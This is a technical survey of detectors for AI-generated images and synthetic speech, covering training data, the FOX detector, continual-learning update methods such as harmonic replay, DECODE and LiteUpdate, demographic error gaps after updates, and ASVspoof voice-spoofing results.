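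Ren and colleagues conclude that training data matter more than network architecture. Their main evidence comes from three versions of the detector AIDE that have the same architecture but different training data. Mean accuracy was 66% for the version trained on GenImage, a dataset with images from eight generators, 63% for the one trained on ProGAN, and 57% for the one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. These averages are close, but on a dataset with images from 46 mostly recent generators, the three versions' accuracies spanned about 50 points.

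Their results for another detector, DRCT, suggest the opposite. DRCT has four versions, each pairing one of two networks with one of two sets of training images.

| Network | Trained on | Accuracy on images from six diffusion models | Accuracy on WildFake, a mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.9% | 52.3% |
| CLIP-ViT | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 96.4% | 51.7% |
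| ConvNeXt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 70.8% | 27.0% |
| ConvNeXt | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 67.4% | 27.6% |

Changing the training images moved accuracy by at most 3.4 points, while changing the network moved it by 24 to 29 points. The choice of training set probably mattered little because the two sets came from successive versions of the same generator. Both cases suggest that training data matter a lot when the training sets are very different, and that the network matters too, including what it learned before being trained to detect fakes.

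### How many generators a training set needs

Ren and colleagues describe Community Forensics as an ensemble of five models and take its success as evidence for ensembles. Park and Owens describe it as a single network trained on images from an unusually large number of generators, so its success is better evidence for varied training data than for ensembles.

Park and Owens wrote a program that downloaded text-to-image models from Hugging Face in order of popularity and generated about 400 images with each. This gave them 1.9 million images from 4,763 models, apparently all latent diffusion models and mostly derived from Stable Diffusion. They added 774,000 images from 19 models hand-picked for variety, including GANs and models that generate pixels directly. They trained a detector on all of these and 2.7 million genuine images, then tested it on 21 other generators, 11 of them commercial.

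| Training images | Generators in training | Accuracy on the 21 unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN only | 1 | 51% |
| GenImage | 8 | 82% |
| RED140 | 140 | 56% |
| Community Forensics | about 4,780 | 89% |

The detectors in the table don't all use the same network, so the comparison is rough. Even so, RED140 did much worse than GenImage despite having many more generators, so a large number of generators is not enough on its own. RED140 also has only about 1,000 images per generator, but Park and Owens's other experiments suggest this is not the main problem.

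In one experiment, the training set stayed at 100,000 images while the number of latent diffusion models used to generate them varied from 3 to 3,333. Detection performance rose steadily with the number of models and began to flatten after about 1,000. It also improved on images from GANs and from models that generate pixels directly, although the training set included neither.

In another experiment, Park and Owens compared training a detector on images from 1,000 randomly chosen models with training it on images from the 10 most downloaded. The detector trained on 1,000 models did better at every training set size, and adding images stopped helping much at around 27,000, or 27 per model. Its advantage was larger in accuracy than in average precision, which, like AUC, does not depend on a threshold. They suggest that a varied training set helps set the threshold correctly.

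In the third experiment, a detector trained on the 19 hand-picked models did about as well on commercial generators as one trained on the 4,763 downloaded ones, and a detector trained on both did better than either. Another hundred variants of Stable Diffusion would therefore probably add little to a training set that already has a thousand, while a single model with a new design could add much more.

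Park and Owens found that it made almost no difference whether the fakes were generated from captions of the training set's genuine images. This conflicts with advice from other work on detectors, and pairing images this way did help Yermakov and colleagues' face-swap detector. Park and Owens think that pairing may matter less when there is a lot of data.

They also ask people not to use their dataset to train detectors for real use, because the error rates are still too high for many critical applications.

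### FOX, a detector that does better on new generators

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou et al., 2026) gives the best evidence that a frozen image detector can keep working on newer generators. Its detector, FOX, had a mean AUC of 0.934 on 14 generators released after December 2024, none of which were in its training data.

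FOX starts from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model trained without labels on about 1.7 billion images. Models of this type learn to represent different views of a picture, such as crops, in the same way. Giakoumoglou and colleagues chose DINOv3 after freezing eight pretrained models, training the same small classifier on each, and testing them on five older generators. DINOv3 had a mean AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.881 for CLIP, which learns from captions and is the usual choice for detectors.

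They then adapted DINOv3 slightly by training a small set of additional weights and stopped early. The stopping point affected how well the detector worked, but every version they tried had an AUC of at least 0.994 on held-out images from the training dataset, so they could not use those images to tell good versions from bad ones. They instead chose the version that did best on Chameleon, a separate collection of labelled images. On the five older generators, this version had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.950 for the version chosen on the training dataset's own images and 0.988 for DINOv3 left frozen.

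FOX also generates an explanation of each verdict, but Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained the detector first and froze it before training the explanation component. Training both together lowered the mean AUC on unseen generators by 0.04.

They tested FOX on 33 generators and ran the three specialised detectors from the Community Notes study on the same images. The table averages their results for each generator.

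| Detector | Mean AUC on 19 generators released by December 2024 | Mean AUC on 14 later generators |
|---|---|---|
| FOX | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| B-Free | 0.965 | 0.863 |
| SPAI | 0.862 | 0.691 |
| RINE | 0.685 | 0.441 |

All four did worse on the later generators, which supports the finding from X on cleaner images and with known generators. FOX lost the least. After retraining on FOX's data with the same stopping rule, RINE's AUC on the later generators rose to 0.837, SPAI's to 0.825 and B-Free's to 0.888. New training data recovered much of the loss, and FOX's design accounts for the rest of its lead. DINO-MAC, which also uses DINOv3 and won the 2026 contest on damaged face images, reached only 0.856 with the same training, so DINOv3 alone doesn't explain FOX's lead.

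Of the 360,000 fakes in FOX's training data, 98.4% came from one generator, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is almost the opposite of Park and Owens's approach. FOX may have needed less variety in its own training data because DINOv3 had already learned from a large and varied collection. The Chameleon images also gave the developers some feedback from outside the training data, and an operator copying the method would need a labelled collection like Chameleon.

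### What FOX's AUC hides

A detector can have a high AUC but low accuracy at a fixed threshold. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that on Adobe's Firefly, an AUC of 0.900 goes with an accuracy of only 58.7% at a threshold of 0.5.

Recall can be worked out from these figures. When a test has equal numbers of real and fake images, accuracy is (R + 1 − F)/2, where R is recall and F is the false positive rate. FOX was 99.8% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.3, so F was at most about 0.4%. The same genuine photographs were used for every generator, so F was the same for all of them.

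| Generator | AUC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.5 | 0.999 | 98.6% | 97% |
| Veo 3 | 0.993 | 94.3% | 89% |
| Z-Image Turbo | 0.950 | 83.4% | 67% |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.966 | 79.2% | 59% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.949 | 72.9% | 46% |
| Firefly | 0.900 | 58.7% | 18% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 0.536 | 53.8% | 8% |

The same calculation, adjusted for generators with fewer images, gives an average recall of about 80% on the 19 older generators and 65% on the 14 later ones. A detector with an AUC of 0.934 can therefore miss about a third of the fakes.

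Part of this loss comes from a very strict threshold. An operator who could accept a false positive rate of 1% might lower the threshold and catch more fakes, and would need only genuine images to set it. But the threshold that suits one generator misses many fakes from another, and operators don't know in advance which generators people will use.

The low false positive rate may not hold on social media. B-Free's accuracy figures imply that it flagged at most about 2% of the genuine photographs in FOX's test, but it flagged 28% of the genuine images from X. Wrong labels probably explain a little of that difference, and repeated compression, screenshots and added text may explain more. FOX held up better than the other detectors when its developers compressed, shrank or blurred the images, but they did not test it on posts from X.

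The test also covers a short period. Some of the 14 "later" generators are older than parts of FOX. For example, Lumina-Image 2.0 came out in early 2025, and FOX uses DINOv3, which Meta released that August. The result is good evidence that FOX can handle generators it was not trained on, but weaker evidence that it will still work on those released a year from now.

FOX fails most clearly on images from FLUX.2 Klein, an open-weight model. Its AUC on them is 0.536, little better than chance, so no threshold would help. Yet DeFake, a detector from 2023 that did worse than FOX on average, had an AUC of 0.865 on the same images. An operator could run both detectors and accept the extra false alarms, or add FLUX.2 Klein's images to FOX's training data.

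## Updating an image detector as generators appear

Adding one generator's images to a detector's training data is straightforward, but doing so repeatedly for years is harder. Retraining on all the images collected so far takes more computation each time, while training only on the newest ones makes the detector worse at detecting images from older generators. Researchers compare ways of handling this by arranging generators in order of release and updating a detector step by step, as its developer would have had to do.

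### A benchmark in order of release

Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, sorted 36 image generators by release date, from CycleGAN in March 2017 to two versions of FLUX.1 in August 2024, and divided them into nine windows of four. Each generator contributes 4,000 fakes for training and 1,000 for testing, with an equal number of genuine photographs. The protocol works as follows:

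1. Train the detector on the four generators in the first window.
2. Test it on the four generators in the next window, which it has not trained on (the "next period").
3. Test it on all the generators it has trained on so far (the "past period").
4. Add the next window's images to the available training data, update the detector, and repeat.

The main score is the AUC on the period after each update, averaged over the eight updates that have a next period. The organisers compress, blur, resize and crop the test images to resemble pictures shared on social media. They also limit training so that a moderately sized model needs about 24 hours on a workstation with one recent GPU.

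Each window contains the same number of generators, but the windows differ in length. One runs from September to November 2021 and another from March 2019 to November 2020, so a good score on the next window doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. In a similar test that Adobe researchers ran in 2023 with 14 generators, accuracy dropped sharply when generators with a very different architecture appeared.

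### Retraining on everything, or on a sample

In November 2025, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, used this benchmark to compare ways of updating a detector. They tried each one on four pretrained networks of different sizes, with three runs per combination:

- **Full retraining.** Train on all the images collected so far, starting from the current detector.
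- **Restarting.** Train on the same images, but start again from the original pretrained network.
- **New images only.** Train the current detector on the latest window alone.
- **Replay with a fixed memory.** Train on the new window plus 10,000 or 20,000 stored fakes, divided equally among the old generators.
- **Harmonic replay.** Store fewer images of each generator as it ages. The reported costs imply that the previous window contributes 16,000 old fakes, the one before it 8,000, the one before that 5,333, and so on.

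The table averages the results over the four networks. Compute is the average cost of an update relative to full retraining.

| Strategy | AUC on the next window | AUC on past windows | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.901 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Restarting | 0.867 | 0.933 | 100% |
| New images only | 0.871 | 0.910 | 23% |
| Replay, 10,000 images | 0.882 | 0.938 | 30% |
| Replay, 20,000 images | 0.884 | 0.943 | 36% |
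| Harmonic replay | 0.892 | 0.949 | 43% |

Compared with full retraining, harmonic replay lost less than 0.01 of AUC on future generators and needed less than half as much training. The difference in training grows over time. In the last update, harmonic replay trained on about 75,000 images, compared with 288,000 for full retraining. Pellegrini and colleagues estimate that after 24 windows, which they equate to 20 years, an update would need 12% as much training as full retraining.

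Training only on new images did little harm on the next window, probably because the newest generators are usually the most similar to the ones that follow. It did more harm on past windows, where AUC was 0.03 below full retraining for DINOv2, the strongest of the four networks, and 0.10 below for the smaller ResNet-50.

Restarting did surprisingly badly, since it used the same images as full retraining. Pellegrini and colleagues conclude that the earlier weights are useful, but part of the benefit may come from more training. By the last update, a detector that kept its weights had trained on the oldest images nine times, while a restarted one had trained on them once. In a separate experiment, making four passes through the data instead of one raised the average AUC on the next window by 0.036, about the same as the gap between full retraining and restarting.

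The training recipe mattered more than the choice between harmonic replay and full retraining. Compressing the training images up to three times, as social media sites might, raised AUC on the next window by 0.032 without using more computing power. With this change and four passes through the data, DINOv2 reached an AUC of 0.974. An operator with little computing power might therefore do better to improve the recipe first. These figures are all AUCs, so they don't show how many fakes the detectors would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

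### Calculating forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens because training on new images adjusts the same weights that the detector uses for old ones, and nothing in the new data penalises mistakes on the old. To measure it, researchers fill in a table R(i, j), the accuracy on generator j after update i. Here is a made-up example with three generators, A, B and C, in order of release:

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
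|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 (trained on A) | 98% | 60% | 52% |
| After update 2 (trained on B) | 88% | 96% | 58% |
| After update 3 (trained on C) | 80% | 90% | 97% |

Average accuracy after update k covers the generators seen so far:

AA(k) = (1/k) · Σ R(k, j), for j from 1 to k

After the third update it is (80 + 90 + 97)/3 = 89%.

Average forgetting compares the current accuracy on each older generator with the best the detector ever had on it:

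AF(k) = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ [best earlier R(t, j) − R(k, j)], for j from 1 to k − 1

Accuracy on A has fallen from 98% to 80% and on B from 96% to 90%, so forgetting is (18 + 6)/2 = 12 points. These two definitions come from *DECODE* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Forward transfer is the average accuracy on generators that the detector has not trained on yet. With K generators in total:

FT(k) = (1/(K − k)) · Σ R(k, j), for j from k + 1 to K

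The average accuracy is (60 + 52)/2 = 56% after update 1 and 58% after update 2. Guessing would give 50% on a test with equal numbers of real and fake images. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (Fontana, Diko and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with AUC in place of accuracy.

None of these numbers is enough alone. A detector that guesses on every generator has zero forgetting because it never learned anything. The detector with 89% average accuracy now misclassifies one in five images in A's test.

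### Seven years of deepfakes in order

Fontana and colleagues simulated the years 2018 to 2025 month by month, using six public collections of fakes. The earliest contains face-swap videos from 2018, and the latest contains images from Stable Diffusion. Each simulated month, the detector trained on 10, 20 or 50 batches of 16 images. Each collection was half as likely to be drawn from as the next newer one, so with three collections available the shares were 57%, 29% and 14%, from newest to oldest.

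Researchers combined eight update strategies with four small networks that can run on a phone and ran more than 600 simulations, counting different settings. The strategies included replay and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data.

With 50 batches a month, the best strategy for each network had an AUC 0.02 to 0.04 below that of full retraining. The best detector had an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.960 after full retraining and 0.777 after training on new data without protection against forgetting. These results somewhat overstate how well continual learning would work in practice, because the best strategy differed between networks and an operator would not know in advance which to pick. Most other strategies on the best detector's network scored around 0.8.

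Fontana and colleagues report that updating took about 155 times less GPU time than full retraining. The difference was larger for the best detector, which took 4,452 minutes (about three days) to fully retrain once but under 7 minutes for all 80 months of updates. Most of this saving comes from using less data. The updates used 64,000 images in total, compared with 5.8 million for full retraining. In Pellegrini and colleagues' comparison, where every strategy trained on all the new images, the best replay method needed only about 2.3 times less compute than full retraining.

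The detectors did about as well as guessing on future collections, with mean forward transfer between 0.47 and 0.57 for every combination of strategy and network. Strategies that preserved more of the old knowledge did no better on future fakes.

### Does each generator leave its own imprint?

Fontana and colleagues explain this with their Non-Universal Deepfake Distribution Hypothesis, which is that each generator leaves a unique signature that doesn't transfer to others. Under this hypothesis, there is no general "distribution of deepfakes" for a detector to learn, so a detector that isn't updated must fail on new generators, however well it was trained.

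They also estimated how fast the remaining ability decays. The best AUC that any detector reached on the next collection was 0.594, or 0.094 above guessing. On average, the margin above guessing two collections ahead was 54% of the margin one collection ahead. Combining these gives a predicted AUC of

0.5 + 0.094 · 0.54^k

which is 0.551 for k = 1, 0.527 for k = 2 and 0.515 for k = 3.

The results are evidence that small detectors transfer badly between collections, but they don't show that the generators are the reason. The two newest collections, COCOFake and CIFAKE, both contain images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the detectors had learned the generator's imprint, those trained on COCOFake should have done well on CIFAKE, but no detector scored above 0.594 on any next collection. Differences in subject, resolution and file format between the collections probably account for much of the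 failure.

Other experiments contradict the strong form of the hypothesis. On AI-GenBench, even a small network, EfficientNet-B0, had an average AUC of 0.888 on the next window's generators, and FOX, the frozen detector built by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, had an AUC of 0.934 on 14 later generators. AI-GenBench is an easier test in some ways, since its genuine photographs come from the same four sources throughout and several of its generators are closely related. The evidence better fits a weaker hypothesis, that traces often carry over within a family of generators and a detector is most likely to fail when a new design arrives.

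### Updating only when accuracy drops

An operator can skip many updates if some new generators resemble old ones. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, tested a rule for this on 27 generators from October 2017 to August 2024. They trained a detector on the oldest, ProGAN, then measured its accuracy on each new generator in turn and updated it only if accuracy was below 90%. The rule triggered an update for 13 of the 26 later generators.

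Each update used between 100 and 1,000 images from the new generator and a fixed memory of 500 old ones. The method has three other parts. It trains on increasingly distorted copies of the new images, because so few images would otherwise be easy to memorise. It penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier generators. Finally, it averages the old and new detectors' weights:

updated weights = ((T − 1)/T) · old weights + (1/T) · newly trained weights

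where T is the number of generators the detector has been trained on. At the fourth generator, for example, the detector moves a quarter of the way towards the newly trained weights.

The table shows average accuracy at five points in the sequence. Forgetting here is the fall in accuracy since the detector learned each generator.

| After the update on | Wang and colleagues' method | Its forgetting | New images only | Retraining on everything |
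|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake (face swaps) | 99% | 0.1 points | 94% | 99% |
| ADM | 97% | 1.2 points | 80% | 99% |
| VQDM | 96% | 1.6 points | 74% | 98% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 87% | 13.2 points | 52% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 92% | 8.9 points | 74% | 96% |

Forgetting was low for ten updates and then jumped at Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose images were the first in the sequence stored as JPEG rather than PNG files. Wang and colleagues attribute other detectors' failures on the same images to JPEG compression. Compression may also explain this jump, which would mean that the change in file format caused more forgetting than any new generator in the sequence.

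Averaging the weights contributed the most. Without the memory of old images, the method still had an average accuracy of 91% at the end. With only the penalty on changing important weights, it had 79%. Averaging could eventually make the detector slow to learn, because each new round of training counts for less. By the fourteenth generator, new training counts for only 7% of the average.

On a test with equal numbers of real and fake images, a detector that never flags a genuine image can miss a fifth of the fakes and still be 90% accurate, so the 90% trigger would not prompt an update. Separate triggers on recall and the false positive rate would be better. The 90% trigger also needs labelled images from the new generator, and a small sample makes it unreliable. With 100 images, a detector whose true accuracy is 92% would score below 90% about 18% of the time, and one whose true accuracy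 is 85% would score 90% or more and not be updated about 10% of the time.

### Choosing a few useful images

An operator who does update may have only a few images to work with. In *LiteUpdate*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2025) start from a detector trained on 64,000 images, with fakes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and choose images for the update that lie close to its decision boundary, where it is least certain. In the final settings, the detector narrowly misclassified 90% of the 500 chosen images. The other 10% are the correctly classified images that would change its weights the most in further training.

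The chosen fakes come from the old generator, so Lu and colleagues feed the text prompts used to make them to the new generator. This produces a small set of new fakes on subjects that were difficult for the detector. The method requires access to the new generator, which is easy to get when its weights are open.

They then fine-tune two copies of the detector, one on the chosen images and one on randomly selected images, and merge the weights, taking 60% from the original and 20% from each copy. The table gives results for AIDE, the strongest of the three detectors they tested. Before the update, AIDE was 98% accurate on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

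| New generator | New generator, no update | New generator, random images | New generator, LiteUpdate | Stable Diffusion 2.1, random images | Stable Diffusion 2.1, LiteUpdate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79% | 88% | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| FLUX | 77% | 86% | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Midjourney | 78% | 87% | 90% | 88% | 96% |
| DALL-E 3 | 85% | 90% | 93% | 97% | 97% |

On Midjourney's images, accuracy was 78% without an update and 90% with LiteUpdate. LiteUpdate's headline rise from 87.63% to 93.03% "on Midjourney" is the difference between fine-tuning on random images and using LiteUpdate, averaged over Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

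Merging the fine-tuned copies of a detector seems to matter more than choosing the training images. In an ablation with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the two fine-tuned copies averaged 86% and 87% over the old and new generators, and the merged detector averaged 93%. Wang and colleagues also found that averaging weights accounted for most of the improvement. But good selection does seem to reduce the number of images needed. With 1,000 images, LiteUpdate roughly matched a detector fine-tuned on 5,000 random ones.

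The two weaker detectors gained less. FreqNet's accuracy on DALL-E 3, for example, rose from 62% to only 63% with LiteUpdate, but to 72% with random images. Merging the weights preserved what the detectors had already learned but limited how much they learned about the new generator. The main experiments also test only one update from one old generator, so they don't show how errors would build up over a sequence like Wang and colleagues' sequence of 13.

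### Separating the features from the decision

Cai and colleagues at Fudan University argued in July 2026 that updates can damage either of a detector's two parts, and that earlier methods had dealt with only one. The parts are an encoder, which computes an image's features, and a small classifier, which draws the boundary between real and fake. As their detector learned other generators, its AUC on images from Google's Imagen 3 stayed high but its accuracy fell. The features still separated real from fake, but the boundary had moved. Redrawing it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

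The DECODE method treats the two parts separately. For each new generator, it trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and merges it into the encoder. Without any constraint, most of an adapter's effect is concentrated in one of its eight components, which carried 50% to 75% of the total in the paper's tests. Later updates can easily overwrite such a narrow change. DECODE therefore adds penalties that push the eight components to differ from one another and from those of earlier adapters, and to contribute evenly.

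To redraw the boundary, DECODE keeps 50 real and 50 fake images from each generator. After every update, it runs them all through the new encoder and solves for the classifier's weights in one step, using nearly the same formula as RidgeFT, the method for tracing texts to their generators. DECODE has to keep the images because its encoder changes with every update, while RidgeFT, with its fixed encoder, can store sums and discard the texts.

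Cai and colleagues trained on eight generators in an order meant to be difficult, alternating between diffusion models, GANs, face swaps and 3D scenes. The table shows what each part contributed.

| Version | Average accuracy after 4 generators | Forgetting after 4 | Average accuracy after 8 | Forgetting after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapters | 69.5% | 40.2 points | 96.9% | 3.3 points |
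| With the penalties | 91.6% | 10.8 points | 99.1% | 0.8 points |
| With the redrawn boundary | 96.4% | 4.3 points | 97.8% | 2.2 points |
| With both (DECODE) | 98.1% | 1.8 points | 99.4% | 0.4 points |

Plain adapters look nearly adequate at the end of the sequence, but halfway through, their accuracy on the earlier generators had fallen by 40 points. It then recovered, probably because some of the later generators resembled the early ones. An operator has to use the detector after every update, so its lowest accuracy during the sequence matters as much as its final accuracy.

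The finished detector was also 95.4% accurate on 11 generators it had not trained on, compared with 89.1% for the best competitor. Four of the 11 came out in 2025 (FLUX.2-dev, GPT-Image-1.5, Nano Banana and Seedream 4.5), and DECODE averaged 94.3% on them. This is strong evidence that some of what a detector learns transfers between generators. But the fakes for those four came from one collection and the genuine photographs from another, so differences unrelated to the generator may have helped DECODE tell them apart. The training order was also not chronological, so the experiment doesn't show how DECODE would have performed on each generator at its release.

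### Who bears the errors after an update

These studies report accuracy over all images together. Das, Böse and colleagues (October 2026) measured it separately by age, gender and skin tone in *Time to Fake It*. They trained face-image detectors on 11 generators in the order their images became public, from January 2019 to September 2023, and repeated each experiment five times. They trained the detectors using only real and fake labels, then used the demographic labels to measure errors.

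Retraining on everything kept average accuracy close to 99%. SOYO, the best continual method, stores a separate small adjustment for each generator and ended at about 93%. Two replay methods, DER++ and GradMatch, ended at about 88%.

The next table shows the accuracy gap, the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy, on the first generator's test images. Skin tone has ten groups, from lightest to darkest on a standard scale.

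| Detector | Gap by age | Gap by gender | Gap by skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 6 points | 0.2 points | 7 points |
| *After training on all 11 generators:* | | | |
| Retraining on everything | 2 | 0.1 | 6 |
| New images only | 10 | 12 | 41 |
| EWC (elastic weight consolidation) | 11 | 9 | 46 |
| DER++ (replay) | 22 | 3 | 29 |
| GradMatch (replay) | 22 | 3 | 23 |
| S-Prompts (separate adjustments) | 17 | 2 | 29 |
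| PINA (separate adjustments) | 11 | 2 | 53 |
| SOYO (separate adjustments) | 14 | 1 | 55 |

The skin-tone gap grew from 7 points to between 23 and 55 points under the six continual methods. SOYO had the highest overall accuracy of the six but also the widest skin-tone gap, even though it remained more than 90% accurate on this generator's images overall. The gender gap stayed within 3 points for every method except EWC and training on new images only.

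The gaps between skin tones are partly noise. The lightest and darkest groups contain few images, and a few errors can change the difference between the best and worst of ten groups. Results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 13 points across the six methods. But the gap before any update was measured on the same groups, so noise alone can't explain why it grew so much. The table also covers the oldest generator, on which the detectors had the most time to lose accuracy.

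The detectors also missed more fakes in some skin-tone groups than in others. Before any update, recall for a typical group differed from overall recall by 0.2 points. After the updates on the 11 generators, it differed by 6 to 17 points, depending on the method.

A shortage of training images explains only part of this. Replay memories contained each group in proportion to its share of the data, so detectors rehearsed few images from small groups. But SOYO, which predicts which generator's adjustment to apply to each image, did worse on the darkest skin tones even though they made up more of the training data than the lightest. It chose correctly less than half the time for the darkest tones, compared with 50% to 60% for the lightest. Das and colleagues suspect that the detectors lose features specific to certain groups.

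Overall accuracy was a poor indicator of these changes. With DER++, accuracy on the third generator fell only about 6 points from when the detector learned it to the end of the sequence, but the accuracy gap between age groups widened more on that generator than on any other. To catch such changes, an operator would have to test each group separately after every update, using face images labelled by age, gender and skin tone.

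## Voice detectors and new speech synthesisers

Researchers have updated voice detectors with many of the same methods, and they have a longer record of testing these detectors on new synthesisers. ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that began in 2015, is named after automatic speaker verification, software that checks a caller's identity by voice. In the first edition, a verification system had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.42% against human impostors and 45.79% against the most effective synthesiser (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015, *ASVspoof 2015*).

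Every edition of the ASVspoof challenge except the 2017 one, which covered only replayed recordings, has tested detectors on synthesis methods absent from the training data. The series has therefore repeatedly measured how well detectors handle new synthesisers.

### Results from 2015 to 2024

In a 2015 competition, 16 teams trained detectors on genuine speech and on fakes made with five methods. The test included fakes from those five methods and five new ones. One team had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.003% on the familiar methods and 5.23% on the new ones. The winner had a higher EER on the familiar methods (0.41%) but a lower one on the new methods (2.01%).

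The open-source toolkit MaryTTS produced the fakes that were hardest to detect. Some detectors had error rates near 50% on them, no better than guessing. MaryTTS was the only one of the ten methods that did not use a vocoder, which fits Cuccovillo and colleagues' argument that many detectors respond mainly to the vocoder.

| Test | Methods in the training data | Methods in the test | Lowest EER |
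|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, familiar methods | 5 | The same 5 | 0.003% |
| 2015, new methods | 5 | 5 new | 2.01% |
| 2019 | 6 | 2 familiar, 11 new | 0.22% |
| 2021, telephone | 6 | The 13 from 2019, sent over phone and internet calls | 1.32% |
| 2021, deepfakes | 6 | More than 100, with compression | 15.6% |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024), organisers' data only | 8, plus 8 for development | 16 others | 8.61% |
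| ASVspoof 5 (2024), outside data allowed | The same 16 and any outside data | 16 others | 2.59% |

The organisers made the test harder each time, so the table doesn't show that detectors got worse.

*ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winning detector combined several classifiers and that the runner-up had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.86%. The fakes that were hardest to detect were not the ones that most increased the verification system's errors. One voice conversion method, A17, fooled more detectors than any other but raised the verification system's EER only from 2.48% to 3.92%. A text-to-speech method, A16, raised it to almost 65%, but detectors caught it easily, probably because it was also in the training data.

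The 2021 ASVspoof challenge came with no new training data, so teams had to use the clean recordings from 2019. On the telephone task, the best equal error rate (EER) was 1.32%, according to the organisers' first report, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021). On the deepfake task, the best detector had an EER below 1% on a preliminary test set and 15.6% on the final one.

New synthesisers only partly explain this jump. The longer follow-up, *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), broke the winner's errors down by the source of the recordings. The detector's EER on fakes from two new sources was 0.60% when the genuine speech came from the familiar source. When the genuine speech came from the new sources, the EER was 23.4% for one and 17.0% for the other. The detector had probably learned to flag anything unlike the studio recordings it knew, so a bank using it could have rejected many genuine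 customers.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado et al., 2024) describes a detection challenge that replaced studio recordings with speech that thousands of people had recorded on their own devices. The people who made the fakes tuned their synthesisers to fool stand-in detectors trained by the organisers. Two detectors that had done well on earlier editions had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best team using only the organisers' data reached 8.61%. Outside data cut that to 2.59%, mostly through existing models trained on large amounts of ordinary speech.

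These EERs are based on thresholds chosen after seeing the correct answers. The organisers also calculated a threshold in advance from the expected share of fakes and the weight given to each kind of error. The winning detector, which had the 2.59% EER, would have accepted every fake at that threshold, because its scores all lay between 0 and 1 and the threshold was about −0.64. Recalibrating the scores would fix this.

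### Open voice cloners and phone-quality audio

ASVspoof 5 included two voice cloners with public weights, YourTTS and XTTS, which can copy a voice from a short sample without further training. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) gives the winning speaker verification team's results for each synthesiser. YourTTS was the hardest of the 16 methods to detect, both with and without outside data. MaryTTS, the toolkit that detectors struggled with in 2015, was the second hardest without outside data but only the seventh hardest with it.

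YourTTS was still the hardest synthesiser to detect two years later. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an overall EER of 3.60%, but 7.74% on YourTTS and 0.48% on the newer XTTS. This was despite the development data including fakes from another copy of YourTTS, which a contributor had trained separately. Including fakes from one copy of a synthesiser in the development data therefore does not guarantee that a detector will catch fakes from another copy.

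The phone line affected detection less than the synthesiser did. The same detector's EER was between 2.88% and 3.49% for six kinds of compression, including three at telephone bandwidth, and 4.48% for the harshest. But compression isn't the only thing that affects a real call. The 2021 telephone test used real phone networks but had no background noise.

Companies now report much lower error rates on the ASVspoof 5 test. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper from November, reports an equal error rate of 0.14% for its own detector and 0.38% to 0.79% for four competitors. These results are weak evidence of how well the detectors handle new synthesisers, because the organisers published the names of most of the methods used to make the test's fake speech in 2024, and a company can now train on output from the same tools.

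### The EVDA benchmark

*Towards Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Zhang, Yi and Tao, 2024) introduces EVDA, a sequence of eight public collections for comparing methods of updating detectors. Four are in English and date from 2015 to 2021, one consists of recordings of English-speaking public figures, and three are in Chinese. Each supplies 2,000 clips for training and 5,000 for testing, half of them genuine.

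A small network trained on only the first of the eight collections had an equal error rate (EER) between 22% and 45% on the other seven. After the network had trained on all eight in turn, its average EER was 7.80% with no protection against forgetting, 7.48% with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and 4.62% with replay. Replay was the best of the nine methods by a wide margin.

### RegO: restricting which weights can change

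Some operators can't keep old audio, for example because it contains customers' voices. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Region-Based Optimization in Continual Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, designed RegO for this case. It protects the weights that matter for earlier data, which it finds with Fisher information. For a weight θ, this is the average of (∂ log p/∂θ)², where p is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. A high value means that a small change in the weight would alter the detector's answers a lot. RegO works as follows:

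1. After training on a collection, calculate the Fisher information of every weight, once on the genuine clips and once on the fakes.
2. Sort the weights into four groups: important for genuine speech, for fakes, for both or for neither.
3. When new data arrives, split each proposed update g into a part that lies along the earlier update direction ĝ and a part at right angles to it:

   g_p = (g·ĝ/‖ĝ‖²)·ĝ and g_o = g − g_p

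4. Apply all of g to the weights that are important for neither, g_p to those important for genuine speech and g_o to those important for fakes. Weights important for both get β·g_p + (1 − β)·g_o, where β is the share of genuine clips in the batch.
5. Gradually release weights that were important only for older collections, so that the network still has room to learn.

The reasoning is that genuine speech is similar everywhere, so the detector can keep updating in the same direction as before when it trains on real recordings. Fakes differ from one synthesiser to the next, so updates for them are made at right angles to earlier ones, which should interfere least with what the detector has already learned.

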